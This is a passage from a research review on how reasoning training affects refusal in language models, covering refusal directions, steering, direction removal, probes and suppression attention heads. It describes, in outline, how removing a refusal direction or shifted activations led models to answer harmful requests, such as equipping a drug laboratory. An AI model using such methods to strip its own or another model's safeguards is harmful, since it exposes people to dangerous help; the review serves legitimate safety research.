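| Olmo-3-7B-Think (Ri and colleagues) | 70.6% → 30.7% | 1.7 | 21.2% → 49.1% | 1.3 |
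| Phi-4-Reasoning (Ri and colleagues) | 47.3% → 31.9% | 0.7 | 38.5% → 71.9% | 1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (Ri and colleagues) | 26.5% → 22.5% | 0.2 | 44.9% → 48.8% | 0.2 |

In five of the seven rows, the phrase lowered the log-odds of complying by similar amounts on harmful and harmless requests. The largest exception is based on very few harmful answers, since 0.3% of the StrongREJECT prompts is a single prompt. The phrase therefore seems mostly to make the models more cautious overall. If it had restored a displaced ability to refuse harmful requests in particular, it should have affected harmless requests much less.

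An experiment with a trained token gives better evidence that position matters. Yang, Yu and colleagues trained a single artificial token on 1,000 examples of safe behavior, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The token reduced harmful compliance to 2.2% in the distilled Llama model and 4.8% in the distilled Qwen model when it was placed directly before the reasoning. When they instead trained and placed such a token at the front of the prompt, the rates were 41.9% and 64.9%, higher than with no token.

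### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a model before and after reasoning RL. The tests of opening sentences and single words used distilled models, which may have learned an opener such as "Okay" from the teacher's traces. A model trained by reasoning RL alone may open its traces differently. Cho and colleagues' before-and-after tests can't show whether it does, because a fixed opening phrase replaced the usual first words in both versions.

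Phi-4-Reasoning would be a convenient starting point, because Microsoft made its successor, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, by adding reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ri and colleagues compared only the activations of these two models. Resampling both models' traces on the same prompts would show whether the reinforcement learning changed how often the model refuses and how early in the trace the outcome is settled. Since both models write a thinking block, this comparison wouldn't show what adding the block does.

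Testing displacement itself requires comparing a safety-trained chat model with the same model after GRPO on math. If the thinking block causes the drop in refusals, the two models should refuse equally often when the block is empty.

Researchers could then swap the reasoning traces, so that each model answers after the other's trace. If the starting model complies as often as the trained model when given the trained model's traces, the change in compliance comes from the text of the traces. If the trained model complies more often than the starting model even when both are given the starting model's traces, training has also changed how it responds to the same reasoning. As a control, each model should also answer after a second sample of its own traces, because unfamiliar text may affect a model's answers for reasons unrelated to refusal.

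## Refusal directions before and after reasoning training

Resampling shows how the text a model writes affects whether it refuses, but not whether math training also changed how the model represents harm and refusal before it writes anything. To study that, researchers examine the model's activations, the vectors of several thousand numbers it computes for every token at every layer. If reasoning and refusal share representations, training on math should change the ones that refusal depends on.

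### How researchers find and test a direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one vector. Researchers compute it by running a model on harmful and harmless prompts and subtracting one average activation from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x)$$

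Here $h(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$ at one layer and one token, usually near the end of the prompt. The projection $p(x) = r \cdot h(x)/\|r\|$ measures how far this activation lies along the direction $r$.

Harmful and harmless prompts can have different projections onto $r$, but this may reflect differences in topic or wording, so testing whether the direction affects refusal requires an intervention. Steering adds a multiple of $r$ to the activations while the model writes. If the model then refuses harmless requests, moving along $r$ is enough to cause refusal. Removal deletes each activation's component along $r$. If the model then answers harmful requests, its refusals depended on that direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied both tests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering raised refusals of harmless prompts from 0% to 100%, and removal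 cut refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 1%.

Training could weaken refusal by turning the direction, by reducing its influence on the output, or by moving the activations along it. These changes need separate measurements. In an invented example, the log-odds of refusing are $p(x) - 3$, and the projection is 6 for a typical harmful prompt and 0 for a typical harmless one. The model then refuses the harmful prompt 95% of the time. If training shifts every activation by the same vector and lowers all projections by 2, the model refuses the harmful prompt only 73% of the time. But the shift cancels when we subtract the two averages, so $r$ does not change. The directions before and after training can therefore match perfectly even when the model refuses substantially less often.

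### From base model to chat model

Du and colleagues asked whether a base model's refusal direction still works after post-training, which turns the model into an assistant. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with two models built on it: Meta's Instruct model and a Tülu 3 model that had only supervised fine-tuning. They computed each model's direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then tested it on 100 of each. A response counted as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't".

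| Model tested | Source of the direction | Harmful prompts refused after removal | Harmless prompts refused after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No intervention | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| Tülu 3 supervised | No intervention | 99% | 1% |
| Tülu 3 supervised | Tülu 3 supervised | 79% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 supervised | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
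| Instruct | Tülu 3 supervised | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model. Adding it made the Tülu model refuse most harmless prompts, but removing it left that model's refusals of harmful prompts unchanged. The base direction also had very low cosine similarity to the other two models' directions (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. Their directions for truthfulness, which separate true statements from false ones, were very similar in all three models and transferred with little loss, so the method can detect a direction that survives training.

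The Tülu refusal direction worked well in the Instruct model, although neither model was trained from the other. They share a base model, and their separate post-training seems to have produced partly the same refusal mechanism.

None of this tests reasoning RL. The training that turns a base model into a chat model includes examples of refusal and is supposed to change how the model handles harmful requests. Math rewards aren't meant to do this, so we would expect them to change the refusal direction less.

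Arditi and colleagues suggest that safety training repurposes a representation that already exists in the base model. They took the refusal direction from a chat model and measured how closely the base model's activations aligned with it. Alignment was high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones, much as in the chat model. Du and colleagues cite earlier work that fits this account, in which a chat model's direction also changed refusal in its base model.

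The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Arditi and colleagues applied the chat model's refusal direction to the base model, whereas Du and colleagues computed a new direction from the base model and applied it to the chat model. A base model that refuses only 21% of harmful prompts gives little evidence about which candidate direction controls refusal. Du and colleagues also chose the most effective layer and token position for each direction. If these differed between models, the cosine similarity would be low partly because the vectors came from different layers or token positions.

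### What a change of angle means

A model's refusal direction can change without the model refusing any less. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse, using three methods: ordinary supervised training, supervised training with written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference training. In all three model families, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods. The directions from ordinary supervised training and ORPO were closer to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning, and in Gemma their cosine similarity was still 0.72 in the late layers.

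The Llama model trained with reasoning had the most distinctive refusal direction and also refused more reliably than the model given ordinary supervised training. It gave harmful answers to 6.7% of a set of mostly disguised harmful requests, compared with 34.3% for the other model. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately excluded reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training text, and all their training data included safety examples. Their results therefore show that reasoning text in safety training affects the refusal direction, but not that math training does.

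The choice of prompts can also change the angle between refusal directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) recomputed a direction from 100 small random samples of prompts and found an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the direction from the reference set. The average was 0.70 when the direction came from a different set of harmful and harmless prompts. A similarity of 0.7 between the directions before and after reasoning RL would therefore be strong evidence of a change if both were computed from the same prompts, but weak evidence if they weren't.

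### Removing the direction from reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether a refusal direction still controls refusal when a model reasons first. They used the models from their resampling experiments, which were three distilled models and the safety-trained GPT-OSS-20B. To find each model's refusal direction, they subtracted the average activation on prompts it consistently answered from the average on prompts it consistently refused. One version used the tokens between the end of the user's prompt and the start of the reasoning. The other averaged over all tokens in the thinking block.

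Removing the direction raised harmful compliance in all four models, so refusal in reasoning models still depends partly on such a direction. But removal was less reliable than in the chat models Arditi and colleagues studied, and it typically lowered reasoning benchmark scores by 5% to 30% in relative terms, whereas the loss of general ability in chat models had been negligible. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a single direction separates refusal from other abilities less cleanly in reasoning models.

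This could mean that reasoning training makes refusal and reasoning depend on more of the same representations, as the shared-representation explanation predicts. A simpler explanation for the lost ability is that reasoning models write longer answers, which leaves more room for errors. Suppose removal has a 0.01% chance of causing a fatal error at each token. It would then cause a fatal error in about 3% of a chat model's 300-token answers and about 26% of a reasoning model's 3,000-token answers, even if the direction overlapped equally with other abilities in both models. Comparing the damage on answers of similar length would help separate these explanations.

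Several differences in method also confound the comparison with chat models. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful with harmless prompts, while Yamaguchi and colleagues contrasted refused with answered prompts from a collection with many borderline requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues also gave unfinished responses a compliance score of 0. This avoids overstating the effect of removing the refusal direction, but understates it if removal makes a model ramble. None of the four models had its starting model as a control, and the distilled Llama and Qwen models had no earlier chat version to test for a refusal direction.

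Yamaguchi and colleagues' GPT-OSS-20B example also supports the idea that an excuse in a reasoning trace can be a consequence of weakened refusal as well as a cause. Before removal, the model's reasoning about a request to equip a drug laboratory cited its safety policy and concluded that it had to refuse. After removal, the reasoning speculated that the user might be a scientist with a legitimate research facility, and the model answered in full. A change in the activations produced the excuse in this case, but this is a single example from a model with extensive safety training.

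Intervening on a model's activations changes its reasoning text as well as its answer, so the intervention can affect refusal directly or through the reasoning. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), whose subtitle states that chain of thought disrupts simple steering of refusal, separates these two effects. It steers a model on harmful instructions that the model always refuses without steering. The model keeps its original, unsteered reasoning in one condition, writes new reasoning while steered in another, and has no reasoning in a third. If steering works only when the model can rewrite its reasoning, the refusal direction acts mainly through the reasoning text. Applying this design before and after GRPO would show whether math training makes refusal depend more on the reasoning and less on the model's internal state after it reads the prompt.

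### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

A direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts mixes whether the model represents a request as harmful with whether it will refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while activations at the template tokens that follow cluster by whether the model refuses. Deleting the template tokens lowered the refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

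Steering toward harmfulness can also cause refusals, so refusals alone don't show which direction an experiment has changed. To tell the refusal and harmfulness directions apart, Zhao and colleagues used a task in which steering along them had opposite effects. Yong and Bach ran a similar test on reasoning models, following a harmful request with a question about whether it could cause harm. Steering away from compliance made the models reply that they couldn't assist, whereas steering away from harmfulness made them call the request safe. The compliance and harmfulness directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

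This distinction matters for math training because a model could keep recognizing harm while refusing less, as the earlier toy model did. A direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts might then look intact mainly because its harmfulness part hadn't changed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that the usual direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 with one that separated refused from answered harmless prompts, so the usual direction may partly track harm rather than refusal in general. A before-and-after study should therefore measure both directions.

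### A shift toward compliance after distillation

Yong and Bach compared a model's position along such directions before and after reasoning training, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting model and the distilled s1.1-7B as the trained one. They derived a compliance direction and a harmfulness direction from the starting model. For the compliance direction, they gave it 100 questions about safety under five pairs of opposite system prompts, such as one telling it to always help and one telling it to always decline. They then subtracted the average activation over declining responses from the average over helpful ones. For the harmfulness direction, the system prompts told the model to classify requests as unsafe or as safe.

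On the StrongREJECT prompts, the starting model's activations at the last prompt token projected strongly away from compliance, while s1.1-7B's projected strongly toward it. The gap opened in the later layers. s1.1-7B has not written any reasoning by that token, so excuses in the trace can't explain the difference, though they do seem to add to it. A sentence containing an excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9, while a replacement sentence without an excuse changed neither score by more than 0.2.

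The shift could reflect the format of s1.1's output as well as its willingness to comply. Yong and Bach computed the compliance direction from the tokens of helpful and declining responses. At the end of any prompt, s1.1-7B is about to write something like "Alright, so I need to figure out", which resembles the start of a helpful response more than the start of a refusal. All the StrongREJECT prompts are harmful, so we can't tell from the projections whether harmless prompts moved by the same amount. A larger shift on harmful prompts would be evidence that refusal in particular had weakened, while an equal shift on both kinds would suggest a general change in how the model begins to respond, like the common shift in the invented example above.

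The sign of a harmfulness score can depend on which tokens are used to compute the harmfulness direction. When Yong and Bach used response tokens, harmful prompts had negative scores, as if the models represented them as safe. With prompt tokens, the same prompts had highly positive scores in both models. Scores dropped after an excuse with both methods, so changes within a model or differences between two models are better evidence than whether a score is above or below zero.

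Steering s1.1-7B toward harmfulness after an excuse restored refusals, and stronger steering restored more of them. In one example, the unsteered model explained how to build a hate site as supposed satire, whereas the steered model refused. Steering away from compliance also increased refusals. Because both directions came from the chat model, these experiments also test whether the directions transfer across reasoning training. Both still controlled refusal after that training, whereas Du and colleagues' direction from the base model did not control it in the Instruct model. In s1.1-7B, distillation seems to have left the refusal mechanism largely usable and shifted the model's position along these directions.

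Restoring refusals by steering doesn't prove that the model complied because it perceived less harm, since a strong enough push toward harmfulness might make any model refuse. Testing the same steering on harmless requests would show whether it restores the model's perception of harm or just makes the model more cautious. Retraining gives some independent support for the harm-perception explanation, because s1.1-7B also had a lower compliance score when trained with added safety examples.

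### Directions across a run of reasoning RL

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which studies a direction for reasoning and memorization, points out that GRPO updates all of a model's weights, so a direction found before training may not stay fixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked features of a model's activations over 13 checkpoints of GRPO. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many components that people can try to interpret. The activations changed gradually, and most of the change was in about ten features. The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. The features that changed most were for things like arithmetic operators, LaTeX and the start of a new reasoning step. This suggests that GRPO makes small changes that are larger in the later layer, but it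 doesn't show how activations change on harmful prompts.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, come closest to the comparison needed to test the shared-representation explanation. They trained four instruct models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on math and on code. In separate runs, they trained each model using GRPO with a task-only reward and using ordinary supervised training. For two of the models, they also report supervised runs with a KL penalty. They measured directions for seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking, before and after training. GRPO preserved the internal separation between aligned and misaligned behavior, while supervised training weakened it. The KL penalty partly prevented this weakening. Changes in the representations correlated with changes in behavior, with correlations as high as 0.95.

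The behavioral results are consistent with this. Elcock and colleagues measured 15 aspects of behavior in each model and averaged the results over math and code training. The average change was 1.5 percentage points after GRPO and 5.0 after supervised training. After GRPO, only 3 of the 60 combinations of model and behavior changed by clearly more than 5 points, and none of the 3 involved refusal of plain harmful requests. But a 5-point margin would not rule out a rise in harmful compliance like the 4-point one in Cho and colleagues' 32B model, and averaging could hide opposite effects of math and code training.

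These results suggest that reasoning RL doesn't greatly disrupt refusal representations, but they don't rule out a smaller disruption. A high correlation between internal and behavioral change could come mostly from the supervised runs, where both changes were larger. The correlation also can't show whether the old direction still controls refusal, because testing that requires steering with the direction or removing it. No published study appears to have taken a refusal direction from a chat model, trained that model with a task-only reward, and then tested whether the direction still controls refusal.

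All three clear changes after GRPO occurred in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and two of them are relevant to the attempt disposition. The model refused more requests written to get around its safety training, but it also answered more questions about things that don't exist. If a single tendency to attempt every task controlled both behaviors, attempts at both kinds of prompt should have risen or fallen together. Elcock and colleagues caution that this model had unusual scores on these measures before training, so the result may not generalize.

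Activations offer another way to test the link between abstention and refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares prompts a model declines for lack of knowledge with prompts it declines for safety. It uses 213 matched sets of four prompts in three instruct models and in versions of them with extra training to refuse. At every layer, activations were less similar between the two kinds of declined prompt than between their matched controls. Shared wording therefore can't explain any direction abstention and refusal share. If such a direction exists and math training moves the model along it, the shift should also appear on harmful requests in Shi and colleagues' models, which almost stopped abstaining.

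A recent experiment strengthens the case for examining the internals of models trained by reasoning RL. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started from a partly trained OLMo-2-1B model and made two versions that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining. They trained one on ordinary web text and the other on harmful scenarios with critiques and revisions of unsafe replies. Both versions then received the same supervised training, which included examples of refusal. Afterwards, they differed by only about one point in refusal, general ability and instruction following.

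The researchers then used GRPO to train both versions to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with a KL penalty toward the supervised model. Both learned the task equally well, but the safety-text version lost far less of its tendency to refuse than the web-text version. Training with a narrow arithmetic reward can therefore reduce refusal, at least in a small model with little pretraining that learned to refuse from supervised examples alone.

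The detector looked for phrases such as "I cannot" in the first 300 characters of a response. If a model answered harmful requests with a number, the detector would count it as no longer refusing, even though the answer wasn't harmful. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro compared the phrase matching with a trained classifier and found that the two agreed on 97% to 99% of completions. Measuring how many of the lost refusals became usable harmful answers would still require a judge of harmfulness.

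The two versions are well suited to studying refusal directions because they were indistinguishable in behavioral tests before GRPO. Their refusal directions might already have differed in strength or in how much they overlapped with representations used for arithmetic. If so, the overlap before training should predict which version loses more refusals.

### A transfer test for reasoning RL

A direct test could use Elcock and colleagues' models or the two OLMo versions. Researchers would compute the refusal, compliance and harmfulness directions before and after GRPO, using the same prompts, layers and token positions each time. Recomputing each direction from random halves of the prompts would show how much the angle between its before and after versions varies by chance. A second GRPO run with random rewards would show how much that angle changes because of training in general rather than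 rewards for correct answers.

They would then steer the trained model with the starting model's direction and the starting model with the trained model's direction, and repeat both tests by removing the directions instead. If each direction works equally well in both models, training has preserved the mechanism. If the old direction works poorly in the trained model but a new one works well, training has moved refusal to a different representation without necessarily weakening it. If both directions work poorly, that would suggest refusal no longer depends on a single direction. Every test should also include harmless requests, because if steering makes a model refuse everything, the result is weak evidence about how it responds to harmful ones.

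Researchers should measure projections onto the refusal direction separately for harmful and harmless prompts, at the end of the prompt and again after an empty thinking block. If training gave the model a disposition to attempt requests, the projections should shift toward compliance on both kinds of prompt, while the direction itself stays largely intact. If training damaged shared representations, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts should shrink, or the direction should no longer control refusal. If the thinking block alone displaces refusal, the projections should barely change at either point, and the difference should appear only after the model has written some reasoning.

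If training has shifted the model's activations along an intact refusal direction, researchers could test how much the shift matters by moving the activations back by exactly the average change in projection. The shift would explain the loss of refusals if the model again refused harmful requests at the earlier rate, without refusing harmless ones more often than the starting model did. If restoring refusals took a much larger push, most of the loss would need another explanation.

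## Probes of the refusal signal along the thinking block

Measuring a refusal direction at the end of the prompt doesn't show what happens once the model starts to reason. Three studies follow the refusal signal through the response and identify different positions as critical. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, report that the signal stays high during the thinking block and drops at the tokens that close it. Yang, Yu and colleagues find the drop at the first token the model generates. Ri and colleagues find that refusals and compliances are easiest to tell apart at the start and end of the block. All three patterns appear in DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement.

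### A drop at the closing tokens

Yin and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from a model's activations whether it will refuse. For the last-layer activation $h_j$ at token $j$, the probe computes

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h_j) = \sigma(W^\top h_j + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability, which they call the refusal score. For each training example, they gave the model a prompt, its thinking block and the template tokens that close the block, then recorded the activation at the last of these tokens. The refusals were responses to harmful requests from a set called AdvBench. The other examples were ordinary, harmless conversations. The probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples.

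Yin and colleagues then applied this probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the thinking block. In models that often answered harmful requests, the score rose gradually, leveled off and fell abruptly at the closing tokens. This "refusal cliff" was larger in the later layers. Before the drop, the score was about as high as in safer models of the same family. Yin and colleagues conclude that the less safe models recognize harmful requests and intend to refuse them, but that something suppresses the refusal just before the answer.

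When the model's thinking was cut short and it had to answer immediately, the refusal signal dropped less and the model refused more often. This agrees with the resampling experiments, in which longer reasoning made most models more compliant.

### The attention heads behind the drop

The closing tokens are the same in every response, so the cause of the drop must come from earlier text. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. To find the ones responsible, Yin and colleagues took the output of each head at the drop and calculated what it would add to the model's activations if every other head in its layer added nothing. They applied the probe to this contribution $\Delta h_{i,h}$, for head $h$ in layer $i$, without converting the result into a probability:

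$$s_{i,h} = W^\top \Delta h_{i,h} + b$$

A small fraction of heads, which Yin and colleagues call refusal suppression heads, strongly lowered the score. The calculation covers only a head's direct contribution, not what later layers do with its output.

They then disabled these heads by setting their output to zero, and rescaled the result to keep the text coherent. Disabling 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score. Without any intervention, the distilled Llama-8B and Qwen-7B models gave harmful answers to 32.0% and 31.2% of JailbreakBench requests, and to 19.0% and 38.0% of WildJailbreak requests. Disabling 3% of heads brought harmful compliance below 10%. If the percentages of heads refer to all of a model's heads, 3% is about 31 of the 1,024 heads in the Llama model.

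The higher refusal score is weak evidence, because the researchers chose these heads for lowering it. The fall in harmful compliance is much better evidence that the heads affect behavior. But both test sets consisted of harmful requests, so we can't tell whether the model also began to refuse harmless ones. It may also have written less coherent answers, which would usually count as safe. Yin and colleagues disabled at most 3% of heads when generating text, because disabling more could make the output collapse. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads would show how much of the effect is specific to the heads they selected.

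The heads could be carrying the result of the model's thinking into its answer, rather than specifically suppressing refusal. Some heads in a reasoning model must do this at the closing tokens. If the model has already planned a harmful answer, disabling those heads could leave it to respond mainly to the prompt, which would make refusal more likely. Under this explanation, disabling them should also reduce accuracy on math problems, because the model would lose access to its own solution.

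Yin and colleagues also used the drop in refusal score to select safety-training data. For each of 40,000 examples, they subtracted the final refusal score from the score during thinking, then fine-tuned the models on the 700 examples with the largest differences. Harmful compliance on JailbreakBench fell to 5.0% in the Llama model and 3.0% in the Qwen model, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% after training on all 40,000. This is further evidence that a small amount of safety data can restore many refusals, as Yong and Bach found with 50 examples. Yin and colleagues didn't compare the selected examples with 700 random ones, so the result doesn't show that the size of the drop identifies especially useful examples.

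### What the probe detects during thinking

A probe can be unreliable on tokens unlike those in its training data. Yin and colleagues trained their probe at the end of the fixed template of closing tokens, so the low score at the last closing token is their most reliable measurement. The high score during thinking is less certain because the training data had no activations from the middle of a thinking block.

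The score may not measure the same thing in both places, because activations in the last layer are closely tied to the next token. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a late-layer probe that separated abstentions from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B. It used the model's output layer to convert the probe's weights into a score for each token. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", because the probe was detecting the words the model was about to write, and nearly all the abstentions began with "As of my knowledge cutoff".

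Yin and colleagues' probe may similarly detect an upcoming "I'm sorry". If so, a low score at the last closing token mostly shows that the model is about to start answering, and safer models show no drop because they are about to refuse. In the middle of the thinking block, the next word is part of the reasoning, so a high score there must have another cause.

The probe's score could come from the model's representation of harm. In the probe's training data, every refusal followed a harmful request and every other example was harmless, so the probe could have separated them by detecting harm alone. If so, a high score during thinking would show that the model still represents the request as harmful, but not that it intends to refuse. Many models in Yong and Bach's experiments recognized harm in their reasoning and answered anyway.

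*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) describes a probe trained on more varied data. The probe also uses last-layer activations at the token that ends the thinking block, but its 5,234 examples include jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Its test accuracy was lower, at 89%. This may be because harm and refusal coincided less often in these data, though other differences between the studies could also explain it.

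A stricter test of the refusal cliff would use only harmful requests, some that the model refused and some that it answered, and train a separate probe at each position in the thinking block. If the model's internal state favors refusal until the end of the block, probes at earlier positions should have trouble predicting which requests it will answer.

### A drop at the first generated token

Yang, Yu and colleagues measured how far activations point toward refusal, instead of predicting whether the model will refuse. They took their refusal vectors from chat models related to DeepSeek's distilled ones. In each chat model, they looked for the attention heads that most affected its preference between "I", a typical start of a refusal, and "Sure". For the Llama-8B and Qwen-7B chat models, they selected 200 heads. They disabled the heads and recorded how the activations changed at each layer.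 The refusal vector $v_l$ at layer $l$ points opposite to that change. The projection strength at token $t$ averages over the model's $L$ layers:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} h_{l,t} \cdot v_l$$

To check that vectors from a chat model also work in a related distilled model, the researchers steered the distilled models in both directions and measured harmful compliance on JailbreakBench.

| Model | Steered toward refusal | No steering | Steered away from refusal |
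|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama-8B | 21% | 45% | 75% |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 27% | 59% | 87% |

Each change is a shift of 1.1 to 1.5 in log-odds. The vectors therefore influence refusal in the distilled models too, which makes the projections more meaningful than similar activations alone would be.

On harmful prompts, the projections of the distilled and chat models partly matched until the end of the prompt. At the first generated token, the chat model's projection stayed high while the distilled model's fell sharply. Yang, Yu and colleagues call this onset refusal collapse. If $G_t$ is the chat model's projection minus the distilled model's, with $t=-1$ for the last prompt token and $t=0$ for the first generated one, their measure is

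$$R = \frac{G_0 - G_{-1}}{\frac{1}{4}\left(|S^{\text{chat}}_{-1}| + |S^{\text{distilled}}_{-1}| + |S^{\text{chat}}_0| + |S^{\text{distilled}}_0|\right)}$$

The gap widened by 189% for the Llama-8B pair, 20% for the Qwen-7B pair and 100% for the Qwen-14B pair, each averaged over 100 harmful prompts. These are percentages of the average size of the four projections. For example, if the chat model's projection stayed at 10 and the distilled model's started at 8, a 20% widening would mean the distilled model's projection fell to about 6.3. It would fall to 0.8 for a 100% widening and to about −10 for 189%.

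The size of the drop doesn't match how unsafe the models are. The distilled Qwen-7B model had by far the smallest drop of the three, but it complied with more harmful requests than the distilled Llama-8B model on both JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT.

Some of the drop may come from the distilled models' habit of opening with "Okay" or "Alright". Yang, Yu and colleagues built the vectors from heads that affect the choice between "I" and "Sure", so a lower projection on "Okay" is unsurprising. They also found a noticeable drop on harmless prompts in the distilled Llama model, but not in the Qwen-7B model. Comparing the chat and distilled models' activations when both are given the same first word would show how much of the gap comes from the difference in first words.

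The chat models are also not earlier versions of the distilled ones. For example, DeepSeek-AI made the distilled Qwen-7B model from a math-specialized relative of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The gap could therefore come from differences in safety training as well as from the reasoning traces.

An intervention gives better evidence that the activations at this token matter. Yang, Yu and colleagues added the refusal vectors to the distilled models' activations only at the first generated token. A small network set the strength by predicting how far the distilled model's projection lay below the chat model's. Harmful compliance on StrongREJECT fell from 49.2% to 15.0% in the Qwen-7B model and from 37.4% to 7.4% in the Llama-8B model. Forcing the reasoning to start with "Safety" had a similar effect. StrongREJECT has no harmless prompts, so here too the models may simply have become more cautious in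 general.

### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri and colleagues sorted responses by whether the model eventually refused or complied, then compared the two groups' last-layer activations at 100 evenly spaced positions in the thinking block. Their measure of separability is

$$J(t) = \frac{\|\mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t)\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_W(t)}$$

Here $\mu_R(t)$ and $\mu_C(t)$ are the average activations of the refusing and complying responses, and $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_W(t)$ is the total variance within the groups. In Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning, $J$ was high at the first token of the thinking block, fell in the middle and rose again at the end. Ri and colleagues call this pattern the refusal valley.

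The valley could reflect greater variety among traces during reasoning rather than a loss of information about the outcome. Most traces from a given model begin with similar words, but their halfway tokens have little in common, which increases the variance within each group. If the squared distance between the averages stayed at 4 while the variance rose from 10 to 40, $J$ would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. The rise at the end is unsurprising because by then the model has often stated what it is going to do.

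Ri and colleagues also trained a probe to predict refusal from the activation at the first token of the thinking block. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random refused prompt higher than a random answered one, ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across models and prompt types (chance is 0.5). Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances, was between 76% and 88%. The first word alone, such as "Okay", barely predicted refusal in most of the models, so the activation contains information about the outcome beyond the word itself.

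That information could come from the prompt without the model having decided anything. Models refuse some kinds of prompt more often than others. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, refused 58% of the prompts in one harmless test set, 43% in another and 3% in a third. Predicting refusal on these three sets only from which set a prompt came from would give an AUROC of about 0.67. The probe's AUROC is considerably higher, but a classifier that uses the full text of the prompt would be a stricter control than one that uses the first word of the reasoning.

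Ri and colleagues trained separate probes at 20 positions in the prompt and found the outcome hard to predict until close to the end, where all their measures rose sharply. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) finds an earlier peak by swapping activations between harmful prompts and harmless versions with nearly the same wording. Swaps affected refusal most in the middle layers, just after the harmful phrase. The effect then weakened and only partly returned at the last token of the prompt. The location of the refusal signal depends partly on the layer and on whether researchers try to predict refusal or change it.

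### Whether the three results conflict

The three studies measure different quantities, so a single model could show all three patterns. Yin and colleagues estimate the probability of refusal. Yang, Yu and colleagues measure a position along vectors from another model, and Ri and colleagues measure the distance between two groups of responses.

Suppose a model refuses half of a set of harmful requests. During thinking, its average refusal score is 0.85 on the requests it will refuse and 0.75 on those it will answer. At the closing tokens, the scores are 0.95 and 0.05. The overall average falls from 0.80 to 0.50, which looks like a cliff, but the difference between the groups grows from 0.10 to 0.90. If all the activations also shift away from refusal by the same amount at the first generated token, the projection drops there without changing the difference between the groups.

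The studies also measure slightly different positions near the end of the thinking block. Ri and colleagues appear to take their last measurement on the final token of the reasoning, before the closing template in which Yin and colleagues find the drop. An increase in separability just before the template is compatible with a fall in the refusal score inside it.

The interpretations are harder to reconcile than the measurements. If the score during thinking reflects an intention to refuse, the model would intend to refuse many requests that an early probe predicts it will answer. Most of this conflict disappears if the score reflects recognition of harm, because the model could represent a request as harmful throughout its reasoning even though the prompt and the first few sentences had already made an answer likely.

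The activation at any one token does not by itself determine whether the model refuses. *Beyond a Single Direction* reports that steering the distilled Llama-8B model reversed 39% of refusals when its original reasoning stayed in place, 70% when there was no reasoning, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning while being steered. The reasoning text can thus help restore a refusal that steering has weakened, or help maintain compliance once the activations have shifted.

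### Which training produced the patterns

The table lists the models for which the studies describe a pattern and for which the kind of training is known or claimed.

| Model | Training | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | Drop at the closing tokens, drop at the first token, valley |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation | Drop at the closing tokens, small drop at the first token |
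| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | Drop at the first token |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Distillation | Valley |
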